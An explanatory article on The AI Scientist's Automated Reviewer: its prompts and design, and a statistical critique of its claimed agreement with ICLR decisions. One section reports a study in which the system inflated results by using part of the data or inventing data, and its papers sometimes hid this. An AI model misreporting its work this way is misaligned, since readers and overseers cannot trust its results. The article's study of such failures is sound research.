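# The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer and AI-Written Papers at Real Venues

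## The system, the venues and the measures of agreement

The AI Scientist is a software pipeline that uses large language models to do machine-learning research and write it up as papers. The Tokyo company Sakana AI developed it with researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the University of Oxford. Its last component, the Automated Reviewer, is a language model that imitates peer review at machine-learning conferences. It reads each finished paper and returns scores and a verdict of accept or reject. The developers use those scores to judge how good the system's papers are and whether they are improving. In 2025 they also sent three of the papers to human reviewers at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and one scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold.

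### From an idea to a manuscript

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes four phases in producing a paper. A user names a subfield, and the language model proposes research directions, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and a plan of experiments. The system searches the web and Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and drops any idea too similar to existing work. It then runs the experiments, plots the results and keeps notes in the style of a lab journal. It uses the notes and plots to fill in a blank conference template section by section, searching the literature for up to 20 rounds to find citations. In the last phase, the Automated Reviewer reads the finished paper.

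The AI Scientist has two versions. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from August 2024, presented the template-based one. This version starts from a small working program supplied by a human, such as one that trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare, and runs its planned experiments one after another. The template-free version, v2, writes its own starting code and tries many variants of an experiment in parallel, carrying the most promising one forward at each stage. The workshop's reviewers judged three of its papers in February 2025, and *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reported the system and the outcome that April. The *Nature* article, which covers both versions and adds new tests of the Automated Reviewer, went online on 25 March 2026 and appeared in the 26 March issue. The template-free system it describes ran on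 models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, so the system's results reflect that generation of models.

### Why the pipeline has a reviewer at all

The 2024 version produced a paper for less than $15. Lu and colleagues put its output at hundreds of "medium-quality" papers a week, too many for human reviewers to handle. At ICLR in 2025, the average reviewer handled 2.6 papers, and nearly every paper got at least three reviews. At that load, a hundred generated papers with three reviews each would require about 115 reviewers. One automated review cost between 25 and 50 cents in 2024. Sakana AI wrote in its announcement of the *Nature* article that it built the reviewer to evaluate papers at scale "without exhausting human reviewers".

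The other difficulty is that it may take years to learn whether a research result holds up and whether anybody finds a use for it. Developers want to know sooner than that whether a newer language model or a larger computing budget gives better papers, so they chose a review score as a measurable proxy. In the original design, reviews of finished papers would also go back into the system's archive and guide the next round of ideas. In the 2024 experiments, however, Lu and colleagues generated the ideas without waiting for reviews, because that was faster.

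### How a conference decides

Computer scientists publish their finished work more at leading conferences than in journals. ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML are the three most prominent conferences in machine learning. In its 2025 guide, ICLR asks each reviewer to determine what problem a paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the paper supports its claims, and whether the work is significant enough to be of value to the community. The reviewer writes this up with an initial recommendation. Authors and reviewers then hold a written discussion for about two weeks, during which authors often submit a revised manuscript and reviewers may change their scores. In 2025 the average score, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 4.78 before the discussion to 5.14 after it.

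Area chairs, senior area chairs and program chairs make the final decision. An area chair is a researcher responsible for a batch of papers (14 on average in 2025), who weighs the reviews and writes a meta-review, a summary judgement that recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. ICLR's *Area Chair Guidelines* require a meeting with the reviewers for every borderline paper. Under the guidelines, area chairs should base their decisions on the reviews and the quality of the paper, and should not fit them to a curve of scores.

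Acceptance therefore depends on more than a paper's average score. In Paper Copilot's *iclr 2025 statistics*, accepted papers averaged 6.43 and rejected ones 4.77, but the two groups overlap a good deal. At least one paper was accepted with an average of 3.7, and at least one with an average of 7.5 was not.

ICLR (2025) reported 11,603 submissions and 3,704 acceptances in its fact sheet, a rate of 32%. That rate counts every submission, including withdrawn ones, and many authors withdraw when they see poor reviews. Paper Copilot lists 2,993 withdrawals and 4,911 rejections, so about 43% of the papers that received a decision were accepted. In 2026, ICLR accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4% of its 19,525 submissions but 39% of the 13,763 it decided on. Anyone who tests an automated reviewer on ICLR papers has to say whether the papers come from all submissions or only from those that received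 a decision.

Workshops are smaller meetings held alongside a main conference, mostly for preliminary work. The AI Scientist's papers went to the workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), which in 2025 collected negative results from applied deep learning. Its long papers run to four pages. ICBINB's *reviewer guidelines* list rigour, novelty, clarity and fit with the theme as the criteria, and they don't require reviewers to read appendices. The organisers act as the area chair. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) notes that the workshop has no back-and-forth between authors and reviewers.

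The ICBINB workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, and the conference accepted 32%. These rates are not directly comparable because both the acceptance standards and the submissions differed. The workshop received 43 short papers on a single theme, while the conference received more than eleven thousand full-length papers. The review scores are not directly comparable either. On the workshop's form, a 6 meant "marginally above acceptance threshold" and a 7 meant "good paper, accept", and the threshold was presumably the workshop's own.

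### Counting agreement

Researchers test an automated reviewer on papers that a venue has already accepted or rejected, and count how often its decisions match the venue's. Lu and colleagues use ICLR because it is the only main machine-learning conference that releases all its accept and reject decisions, which it does through the website OpenReview. The measures they report all come from a table with four cells, like this one with invented counts for 100 papers, of which the venue accepted 30.

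| | Reviewer says accept | Reviewer says reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue accepted | 24 true positives | 6 false negatives | 30 |
| Venue rejected | 21 false positives | 49 true negatives | 70 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

"Positive" means that the reviewer would accept the paper, and "true" means that the venue did the same as the reviewer. With TP, FN, FP and TN for the four cells, the measures are:

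- Base rate, the share of the pool that the venue accepted: (TP + FN) / all = 30/100 = 30%.
- Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match: (TP + TN) / all = 73/100 = 73%.
- Recall, the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts: TP / (TP + FN) = 24/30 = 80%. The remaining 20% is the false negative rate.
- False positive rate, the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would accept: FP / (FP + TN) = 21/70 = 30%.
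- Precision, the share of the reviewer's acceptances that the venue shares: TP / (TP + FP) = 24/45 = 53%.
- Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on accepted and on rejected papers: (80% + 70%) / 2 = 75%.
- F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 48/75 = 0.64.

AUC (area under the curve) is calculated from scores, while the other measures use verdicts. It is the chance that a randomly picked accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly picked rejected one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

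A rule that rejects every paper unread would agree with the venue on all 70 rejections and none of the 30 acceptances. Its accuracy would be 70%, only three points below this reviewer's, because most of the papers in the pool are rejections. Balanced accuracy gives acceptances and rejections equal weight, so the rule scores 50% on it, the same as a coin toss. Its F1 score is zero.

On ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, Lu and colleagues found that the Automated Reviewer was 65% accurate, no better than rejecting every paper. Its balanced accuracy was 69%, compared with 50% for rejecting every paper, because it recognised most of the accepted papers. However, it also accepted many that ICLR had rejected. At a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions, by contrast, accepting every paper would be 70% accurate.

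The base rate also affects precision and F1, even when the reviewer's recall and false positive rate stay the same. Suppose the invented reviewer, with its 80% recall and 30% false positive rate, judges a pool in which only 10 papers in 100 meet the venue's standard. It accepts 8 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90, so precision falls from 53% to 23% and F1 from 0.64 to 0.36. In a pool where 70 in 100 meet the standard, precision is 86% and F1 is 0.83. Balanced accuracy is 75% in every case. F1 scores from conferences that accept different shares of papers are therefore not directly comparable. And if a pipeline produces few papers that a venue would accept, most of its reviewer's "accept" verdicts can be wrong even though the reviewer scored respectably on conference submissions.

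### What a verdict can be right about

In all these formulas, "correct" means "the same as the venue's decision". A reviewer's judgment of a paper, whether human or automated, can also be compared with what other reviewers think of the paper, or with whether its claims are true and useful.

A venue's decision depends on the committee as well as on the paper. In *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) report that NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two independent committees each, without telling the committees. The two disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. Committees deciding at random, with the same acceptance rate, would have disagreed on about 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Much of this disagreement was luck near the acceptance threshold. In a follow-up survey, chairs whose committees had split called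 the paper a borderline case that could have gone either way in 48% of their answers. An automated reviewer that reproduced one committee's decisions perfectly would also reproduce some of that luck.

Reviewers' opinions inform the decision on a paper but are distinct from it, as the overlapping score ranges at ICLR suggest. The AI Scientist's successful workshop paper has three reviewers' scores but no final decision, because the team withdrew it under a plan made beforehand. Reviewers' opinions are also noisy. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs of NeurIPS in 2014, revisited a two-committee experiment and attributed half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores to subjective differences.

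Seven years later, the scores did not correlate with citation counts among the papers NeurIPS had accepted, but they did among rejected papers that later came out elsewhere. The scores therefore carried some information about later influence, but could not be used to rank the accepted papers by it. Citations are also a proxy, since people cite papers that are wrong and overlook papers that are right.

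It is even harder to judge from a review whether a paper's claims are true, because a reviewer mostly has only the manuscript. One paper from the 2024 system stated that its experiments ran on V100 graphics processors, when they had run on H100s. The system had no way to find out which it was using, and a reader could not have detected the error from the text. This error is harmless, but a mistake in the experiment code can be just as hard to detect from the finished paper.

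Agreement with a venue's decisions is easily confused with accuracy in judging quality. In the 2024 preprint, Lu and colleagues compared their reviewer's false negative rate of 0.39 with 0.52 for human committees and concluded that the reviewer "rejects fewer high-quality papers". But they had measured how often it rejected papers that ICLR accepted. Those papers are high-quality only to the extent that ICLR's decisions track quality, which agreement with ICLR cannot test.

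## How the Automated Reviewer turns a paper into a verdict

The Automated Reviewer in the 2026 article makes six requests to one language model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The model reviews the same paper five times, then gives a verdict based on those reviews. Lu and colleagues include the prompts in the article's supplement.

### From the PDF to a decision

A program called PyMuPDF first extracts the text from the paper's PDF, including captions but not plots or diagrams. The model then receives a prompt that gives it the role of an AI researcher "reviewing a paper that was submitted to a prestigious ML venue", followed by the NeurIPS review form with the conference's 2022 guidelines for filling it in, and then the paper's text. The form includes the notice that reviews of accepted papers will become public. The prompt also has a slot for examples of human reviews, which the final version leaves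 empty.

The model answers in a fixed format that other software can read. It writes a summary of the paper and lists strengths, weaknesses, questions for the authors, limitations and ethical concerns. It also gives numerical ratings for the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, its overall quality from 1 to 10, and the model's own confidence. On the overall scale, 4 means "borderline reject", 5 "borderline accept" and 6 "weak accept". Last, the model enters a separate decision to accept or reject, which need not follow from the overall score. In one review that Lu and colleagues printed in 2024, the paper got a 5 overall and the decision was "Reject".

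The pipeline makes this request five times with an identical prompt. A language model's output is partly random, so the five reviews differ somewhat.

For the sixth request, o4-mini acts as the area chair. Its instructions are to merge the reviews into one with the same format, to be "critical and cautious", and to "find consensus, and respect the opinion of all the reviewers". The printed prompt contains the reviews and the NeurIPS guidelines but not the paper, so the model can't check whether a reviewer has misread something, as a human area chair could. It can only compare the reviews with each other, so it can't correct a mistake that all five share.

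### The 2024 design

The original reviewer ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It already used the NeurIPS form, five reviews and an area chair, but its prompt was harsher. If a paper was bad or the model was unsure, the model had to "give it bad scores and reject it".

Each review then went through up to five rounds of self-reflection, in which the model reread its review and tried to improve it. The model had to check the review for accuracy but "stick to the spirit of the original review unless there are glaring issues". The prompt also included one example review of another paper. In Lu and colleagues' tests, self-reflection and the example each raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Using five reviews instead of one had little effect on accuracy but made the results more stable.

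Errors still got through these checks. The printed review with the score of 5 criticizes a paper on diffusion models, a type of generative model, for not clearly explaining its "autoencoder aggregator". Neither the research idea nor the code changes printed alongside contain an autoencoder, so the phrase may have come from the example review. The review also missed an error in the paper's results, where a rise from 0.090 to 0.093 was described as a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better.

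Finally, Lu and colleagues replaced the model's own verdicts with a score threshold. They tested the reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022, and GPT-4o's own verdicts were far too strict. It rejected 76% of the papers ICLR had accepted and accepted 4% of those ICLR had rejected. Counting every score of 6 or more as an acceptance lowered the first rate to 39% and raised the second to 31%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too lenient, accepting 95% of the rejected papers, and needed a threshold of 8.

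The 2026 version has no self-reflection, no example review and no instruction to reject when unsure. The verdict comes from the area-chair step instead of a score threshold.

### Where the line between accept and reject comes from

Lu and colleagues arrived at the 2026 design through an ablation study, in which they changed one part of the reviewer at a time and measured the effect on its reviews of ICLR papers. About 35% of the papers in the pool had been accepted. The table shows the results, most of which have a 95% margin of error of around 0.1.

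| Setup | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| o4-mini, one review | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| o4-mini, told to accept if unsure | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| o4-mini, told to reject if unsure | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
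| o4-mini with figures | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini, 1 round of self-reflection | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini, 2 rounds of self-reflection | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| o4-mini, 1 example review | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| o4-mini, 2 example reviews | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| o4-mini, 3 reviews | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
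| o4-mini, 5 reviews (final) | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The models differ in how strict they are. For every 100 papers in this pool, ICLR accepted 35. The models' error rates imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would accept 82, o4-mini 59, GPT-4.1 22 and GPT-4o 6. The review form describes what each score means, but evidently not precisely enough for the models to apply the same standard for acceptance.

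The wording of the prompt matters just as much. With the same form and papers, o4-mini's acceptances rise from 59 to 92 when the prompt adds an instruction to accept when uncertain, and fall to 32 when it adds an instruction to reject when uncertain. These shifts are much larger than the margins of error.

A verdict depends on how good the reviewer thinks a paper is and on the reviewer's threshold for acceptance. Telling o4-mini to reject when unsure seems to have changed only the threshold. Balanced accuracy and F1 hardly changed, so the model was about as good at telling accepted papers from rejected ones as before. Its plain accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.74 because the pool contains more rejected papers than accepted ones. Out of every 100 papers, the stricter prompt led the model to correctly reject about 18 more and wrongly reject about 9 more.

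Lu and colleagues write that neither instruction brought a meaningful improvement. That is fair for balanced accuracy and F1, but the accuracy of 0.74 is the highest in the table, above the final design's 0.69. The margins of error on 0.65 and 0.74 overlap, so the gain could be partly due to chance. Comparing the two prompts paper by paper would be a more sensitive test than comparing their margins of error.

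Which prompt is better depends on the papers under review. Suppose a pipeline produces 100 papers, 10 of which meet the conference's standard, and the reviewer makes errors at the same rates as in the ablation. The standard prompt would accept about 49 papers, of which 8 or 9 deserve it. The stricter prompt would accept about 22, of which 6 deserve it. The stricter prompt would therefore raise the share of accepted papers that deserve it from 17% to 27%, but reject two or three more good papers.

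The differences in strictness also make it hard to say which model is the best reviewer. The supplement states that o4-mini beats the other three on all metrics, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both have higher accuracy and far fewer false positives. o4-mini leads on balanced accuracy and F1, though part of that lead may come from how strict it happened to be. In 2024, the threshold of 6 raised GPT-4o's balanced accuracy from 0.60 to 0.65 with no change to its reviews. A fairer comparison would use the best threshold for each model.

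Anyone who swaps the model therefore has to reset the acceptance threshold. The newsletter codepointer, in *[AI-Scientist-v2] Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature* reports that the public code of the template-free system uses GPT-4o for reviews by default. If GPT-4o is as strict there as it was in the ablation, a user who runs the code unchanged gets a much harsher reviewer than the one in the article.

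The standard for acceptance also has to change with the venue. The Automated Reviewer accepted one of Lu and colleagues' three submissions to the ICLR workshop, but only after they adapted its prompt for that workshop. An acceptance therefore means that the paper met a standard the developers set by choosing the model and wording the prompt, with ICLR's past decisions as a guide.

### Five reviews from one model

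Asking the same model five times helps with one kind of error only. Suppose that the score in each review is the score the paper deserves, plus a bias *b*, plus a random error *e*. The bias comes from the model and the prompt, so it is the same in all five reviews, while the random error differs from one review to the next. The average of *n* reviews is then

deserved score + *b* + average of the *n* random errors.

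If the random errors in *n* reviews are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, or about 45% of σ for five reviews. Averaging does not reduce bias. If the model overrates papers with a lot of mathematics by one point, the average of five reviews will vary less than a single review but will still be one point too high.

Combining reviews can even make verdicts worse. If the model wrongly accepts a weak paper in 70% of its reviews, a majority vote among five such reviews would accept it 84% of the time. The area-chair step isn't a strict vote, but its instruction to find consensus probably has a similar effect.

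In the ablation, going from one review to five lowered the false negative rate from 0.15 to 0.09 but the false positive rate only from 0.45 to 0.42. Random variation in a single review apparently doesn't explain most of the wrong acceptances. A different human committee might have accepted some of these papers, and more reviews from o4-mini can't remove disagreement between human committees.

Lu and colleagues chose the five-review version because using five reviews was the only change that improved every measure. Its balanced accuracy of 0.77 was probably inflated by chance. On the larger set of ICLR papers used for validation, the same design scored 0.69, slightly below the single-review score in the ablation. A drop like this is common when researchers pick the best of a dozen noisy results and retest it.

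The researchers' method of calculating balanced accuracy adds to the noise. They discard rejected papers at random until the numbers of accepted and rejected papers are equal, then measure accuracy on the remaining papers. This explains how three reviews could score 0.66 and one review 0.72, even though three reviews had the same or slightly lower error rates. Averaging the success rates on accepted and rejected papers directly gives 0.70 for one review, 0.71 for three and about 0.74 for five. By that calculation, five reviews give a small gain, well within the margin of error.

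Repeating the review could add even less in the 2024 version, because Lu and colleagues ran it at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are, and at such a low value the five reviews would have been nearly identical.

Using different models would make the reviews more independent, though perhaps less than one might hope. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers ran on models from three companies: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Some of this overlap may come from reviewers finding the same real flaw, but the scientists also identified 16 recurring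 weaknesses that the AI reviewers had and the human reviewers didn't, such as a poor grasp of a subfield's conventions and a tendency to exaggerate minor issues. Five reviews from a single model presumably have even more in common.

### What the reviewer has to go on

The Automated Reviewer works from the paper's text and what o4-mini learned in training. It doesn't receive code, experiment logs or figures, and it doesn't search the literature.

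Lu and colleagues say they left out the logs and other intermediate results to make the comparison with human reviewers fair, since humans typically work by "assessing the final paper rather than each intermediate stage". That description of human reviewing is about right. Kim and colleagues note that human reviewers often skip inspecting code for lack of time. Conference submissions also don't normally come with complete experiment logs, so a reviewer that relied on them would be hard to test on ICLR papers.

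The same reason doesn't apply to figures or the literature, because human reviewers can look at plots and search for earlier work. Lu and colleagues did test a version that could read figures, and its error rates were nearly the same. Its F1 score was much lower, at 0.46 compared with 0.62, probably because a smaller share of the papers in its test were accepted ones. The numbers in that row of the table are consistent only if about a fifth of the papers were accepted, compared with about a third in the other rows, and a lower base rate reduces F1.

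So figures didn't help o4-mini predict ICLR's decisions. They may matter more for the pipeline's own papers, where common faults include figures that fail to display or that appear in both the main text and the appendix.

Without a literature search, the reviewer has to rely on its training data to judge novelty. It can't compare the paper with work that appeared after that data ends, and it can't look up references to check that they exist. Other parts of The AI Scientist already search Semantic Scholar for ideas and citations, and Lu and colleagues call adding this search to the reviewer a promising direction.

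The argument from fairness is weakest when the reviewer judges the pipeline's own papers, because their code and logs exist. The template-free system, for example, saves the code, results and error messages of every experiment in a structured file. The reviewer also needs this material more, because it is less certain that The AI Scientist ran the experiment it describes, which a reviewer can usually assume of human authors.

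The main idea of the diffusion paper, for example, was to process an enlarged version of the input in a separate branch of the network, but the code used only the first two dimensions of the enlarged input, so in effect it wasn't enlarged. Lu and colleagues found that their reviewer had only partly caught the paper's real shortcomings. In the language modelling experiments, a common failure was code that leaked information to the model about the text it was supposed to predict. The results looked excellent, and a reader of the finished paper would take them for a success.

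Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how much an automated auditor misses when it reads only the paper. They used projects from the template-free AI Scientist and from a similar system called Agent Laboratory, and looked for four faults:

- choosing benchmarks that make good results easy
- letting test data leak into training
- misusing a metric
- trying many methods on the test data and reporting only the best

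The test used 200 cases for each fault, half with the fault and half without. The auditor was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions on what to look for. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. The added material raised the share of faults it found from 47% to 78% and lowered its false alarm rate from 44% to 30%.

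Part of this gap comes from the design of the test. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues planted them. For data leakage, they altered the code and the logs. If they left the paper unchanged, no reader could have found the leak from the paper alone, so the rise in accuracy from 46% to 80% with the extra material is unsurprising. The rise from 54% to 70% for reporting only the best of many attempts is more informative, because the systems seem to do this without any planting.

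In another experiment by Luo and colleagues, the template-free AI Scientist produced a serious fault on its own. They gave it datasets in which they had secretly made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so no honest method should score much above 80% or 70%. In 4 of 20 runs, the system reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had used only part of the data or made up new data, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention this. A reviewer with only the paper would see a near-perfect result and might well rate the paper higher for it.

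Access to the files helps a capable reviewer. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the AI reviewers could open code and supplementary material. One, reviewing a paper on simulating molecules, noticed that the code passed a matrix to a standard routine without any safeguard. It reproduced the step with a difficult matrix, and the program crashed. On a measure that combined correctness, significance and evidence, the reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60%, compared with 48% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. However, one of the main reasons AI reviewers made incorrect criticisms was that they lost track of material spread across long papers and supplementary files. Giving the Automated Reviewer the full record would let it catch faults it cannot find now, but would also give it more material that it could misread.

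## What the comparison with ICLR decisions measured

In the *Nature* article, Lu and colleagues write that the Automated Reviewer predicts conference decisions "on par with human reviewers". To test this, they ran it on two sets of ICLR papers and compared its verdicts with the conference's decisions. One set has 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and o4-mini may have seen some of them in training. The other set is from 2025, after the model's training data ends. The figures for human reviewers come from a different conference, NeurIPS, where two committees judged the same papers in 2021.

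### The results

| Measure | Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | Always reject, 2017–2024 | Always reject, 2025 | Random decision, 2017–2024 | Random decision, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.63 ± 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
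| F1 | 0.49 | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.67 ± 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.69 ± 0.09 | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.52 ± 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| False negative rate | 0.52 | 0.17 ± 0.08 | 0.17 ± 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

The Automated Reviewer would accept 83% of the papers that ICLR accepted, both up to 2024 and in 2025, whereas one NeurIPS committee accepted only 48% of the papers that the other accepted. But the Automated Reviewer would also accept 45% of the papers ICLR rejected up to 2024 and 52% of those it rejected in 2025, while the NeurIPS committee accepted 17% of the papers that the other rejected. The supplement lists this false positive rate among the measures on which the reviewer is "comparable" with humans, which is hard to reconcile with a rate two and a half to three times as high.

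Most measures in the table have margins of error of about ±0.10, which would fit a sample of about 100 papers. With 1,000 papers, the margin on accuracy should be about ±0.03. The margins on balanced accuracy do fit a sample of 1,000.

The AUC figures were probably calculated from the reviewer's accept-or-reject verdicts instead of its scores from 1 to 10. For the Automated Reviewer in both periods, and for nearly every variant in the ablation, the printed AUC equals the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, within rounding, as it would if calculated from verdicts. If so, the AUC figures only repeat balanced accuracy, and nothing in the table measures how well the scores rank papers, which is what AUC is supposed to do. This matters because Lu and colleagues later use the scores, not the verdicts, to compare versions of their system.

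In 2024, Lu and colleagues compared the GPT-4o version's scores with human reviewers' scores on 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022. The model's score had a correlation of 0.18 with the average score of a paper's human reviewers, while two human reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of 0.14. Lu and colleagues correctly concluded that the model aligned more closely with the average reviewer than individual reviewers did with each other, but an average of several reviewers is easier to correlate with because it is less noisy than one reviewer. If single reviewers correlate at 0.14, one reviewer should correlate at about 0.21 with the average of three others. By that standard, the model did slightly worse than a human.

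The same test produced the first comparisons with NeurIPS. The reviewer's own verdicts matched 70% of ICLR's decisions, close to the 73% for human committees, but the reviewer's F1 score was only 0.37 because it accepted so few papers. The F1 score of 0.57 that the preprint called "superhuman" came from accepting every paper with a score of 6 or more, which lowered accuracy to 66%. Accepting all 500 papers unread would have given an F1 score between 0.54 and 0.58, depending on which of the preprint's figures one uses for the share of accepted papers.

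### Two committees for the same papers

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues set up the NeurIPS experiment as the conference's program chairs and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). They picked 10% of the submissions at random and assigned each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers. They split these people at random into two committees, under different senior area chairs. Authors learned of the experiment shortly before the reviews came out, and they had to answer each committee separately.

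The experiment covers 882 papers. Lu and colleagues leave out the 118 that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and they count both talks and posters as acceptances. They treat one committee's decision as the correct answer and the other's as the prediction.

| | Other committee accepts | Other committee rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One committee accepts | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| One committee rejects | 96 | 462 | 558 |
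| Total | 195 | 569 | 764 |

These counts agree with the organisers' own report. Its table separates oral presentations, spotlights (a tier between orals and posters) and posters, and adding up the combinations that both committees accepted gives 99. The measures follow from the four cells:

- Accuracy: (99 + 462) / 764 = 0.734
- F1 score: 2 × 99 / (2 × 99 + 107 + 96) = 198 / 401 = 0.494
- False positive rate: 96 / 558 = 0.172
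- False negative rate: 107 / 206 = 0.519
- Balanced accuracy: (99/206 + 462/558) / 2 = (0.481 + 0.828) / 2 = 0.654

Balanced accuracy should therefore be 0.65, but the article reports 0.66. This is probably because rejected papers were discarded at random, and the result depends slightly on which 206 remain. In the article's significance tests, the same human data give 0.660 in one comparison and 0.663 in the other. The error is harmless, and the article's higher figure slightly favours the humans.

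The figures that the article labels "human reviewers" are for whole committees. Each committee had several reviewers and an area chair, who read the authors' replies and discussed the paper before deciding. Matching their level of agreement would be impressive for a program that reads a paper's text once, without the authors' replies.

### Where the higher F1 score comes from

Lu and colleagues report that the Automated Reviewer's F1 score is higher than the human score by 0.13 for the older papers and 0.17 for the 2025 papers. These are the only statistically significant differences in the comparison, and both are far larger than chance would explain. The article's claim that the reviewer is "superior" to human committees is based largely on them.

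Part of the difference comes from the acceptance rate, which was higher in the ICLR pools. Always rejecting is 65% accurate on the older papers and 56% on the 2025 papers, so ICLR had accepted 35% and 44% of them. In the NeurIPS table, the acceptance rate is 27% (206 of 764).

The Automated Reviewer is also lenient. Out of every 100 older papers, it would accept 29 of the 35 that ICLR accepted and 29 of the 65 that ICLR rejected, or 58 in all. Half of its acceptances would match ICLR's, a precision of 0.50. For 2025, it would accept 66 papers in 100, with a precision of 0.56.

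Such leniency can raise an F1 score. If ICLR accepted a share *b* of the papers in the pool, a reviewer that accepts every paper has a recall of 1 and a precision of *b*, so its F1 score is 2*b*/(1 + *b*). That is 0.52 for the older papers and 0.61 for 2025. The article includes a baseline for rejecting everything but none for accepting everything. The Automated Reviewer's F1 score is higher than that of accepting everything by 0.10 for the older papers and 0.06 for 2025.

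The NeurIPS committees' F1 score would also be higher on ICLR's pools. With the same recall (0.481) and false positive rate (0.172), it would rise from 0.49 to 0.53 in a pool with 35% acceptances and to 0.57 in one with 44%. This would close about a third of the gap for the older papers and two fifths of the gap for the 2025 papers.

Most of the remaining gap comes from strictness. One can estimate how much by assuming that the committees and the Automated Reviewer both judge papers on a scale where accepted and rejected papers form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, measures how well a judge separates the two groups. The judge's strictness depends on where it sets the threshold for acceptance, which doesn't affect this distance. The error rates imply a distance of 0.90 for the NeurIPS committees, and for the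 Automated Reviewer, 1.08 on the older papers and 0.90 on those from 2025. One can then move the committees' threshold until they accept as many of the rejected papers as the Automated Reviewer does.

| F1 score | ICLR 2017–2024 pool | ICLR 2025 pool |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every paper | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Human committees, as strict as at NeurIPS | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Human committees, as lenient as the Automated Reviewer | 0.60 | 0.67 |
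| Automated Reviewer | 0.62 | 0.67 |

In the 2025 pool, accepting every paper unread gives a higher F1 score than the human committees achieved, so a higher F1 score is not enough to show that a reviewer is better than humans. When the Automated Reviewer and the committees are made equally strict, the Automated Reviewer's lead is 0.02 or 0.03 for the older papers and disappears for 2025. The bell curves are a simplification, but the organisers' data support the same conclusion. NeurIPS chairs marked some rejected papers as ones that could move up. If both committees had accepted those too, their acceptance rate across all 882 papers would have risen from 23% to 34% and the F1 score between them from 0.49 to 0.57, but their agreement beyond chance would not have improved.

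Lu and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that the difference between the two groups of papers could explain the reviewer's higher F1 score, but they don't discuss the reviewer's leniency.

Balanced accuracy is the fairer comparison, because it doesn't depend on the share of accepted papers and depends less on strictness. On this measure, the Automated Reviewer and the committees score about the same. The tests on balanced samples found no significant difference in either period, although the article describes its results as statistically significant. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two are equal. Judging by the sample sizes, the Automated Reviewer could be anywhere from three points worse to nine points better than the committees on the older papers, and from six points worse to five points better on those from 2025.

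### Different conferences and different papers

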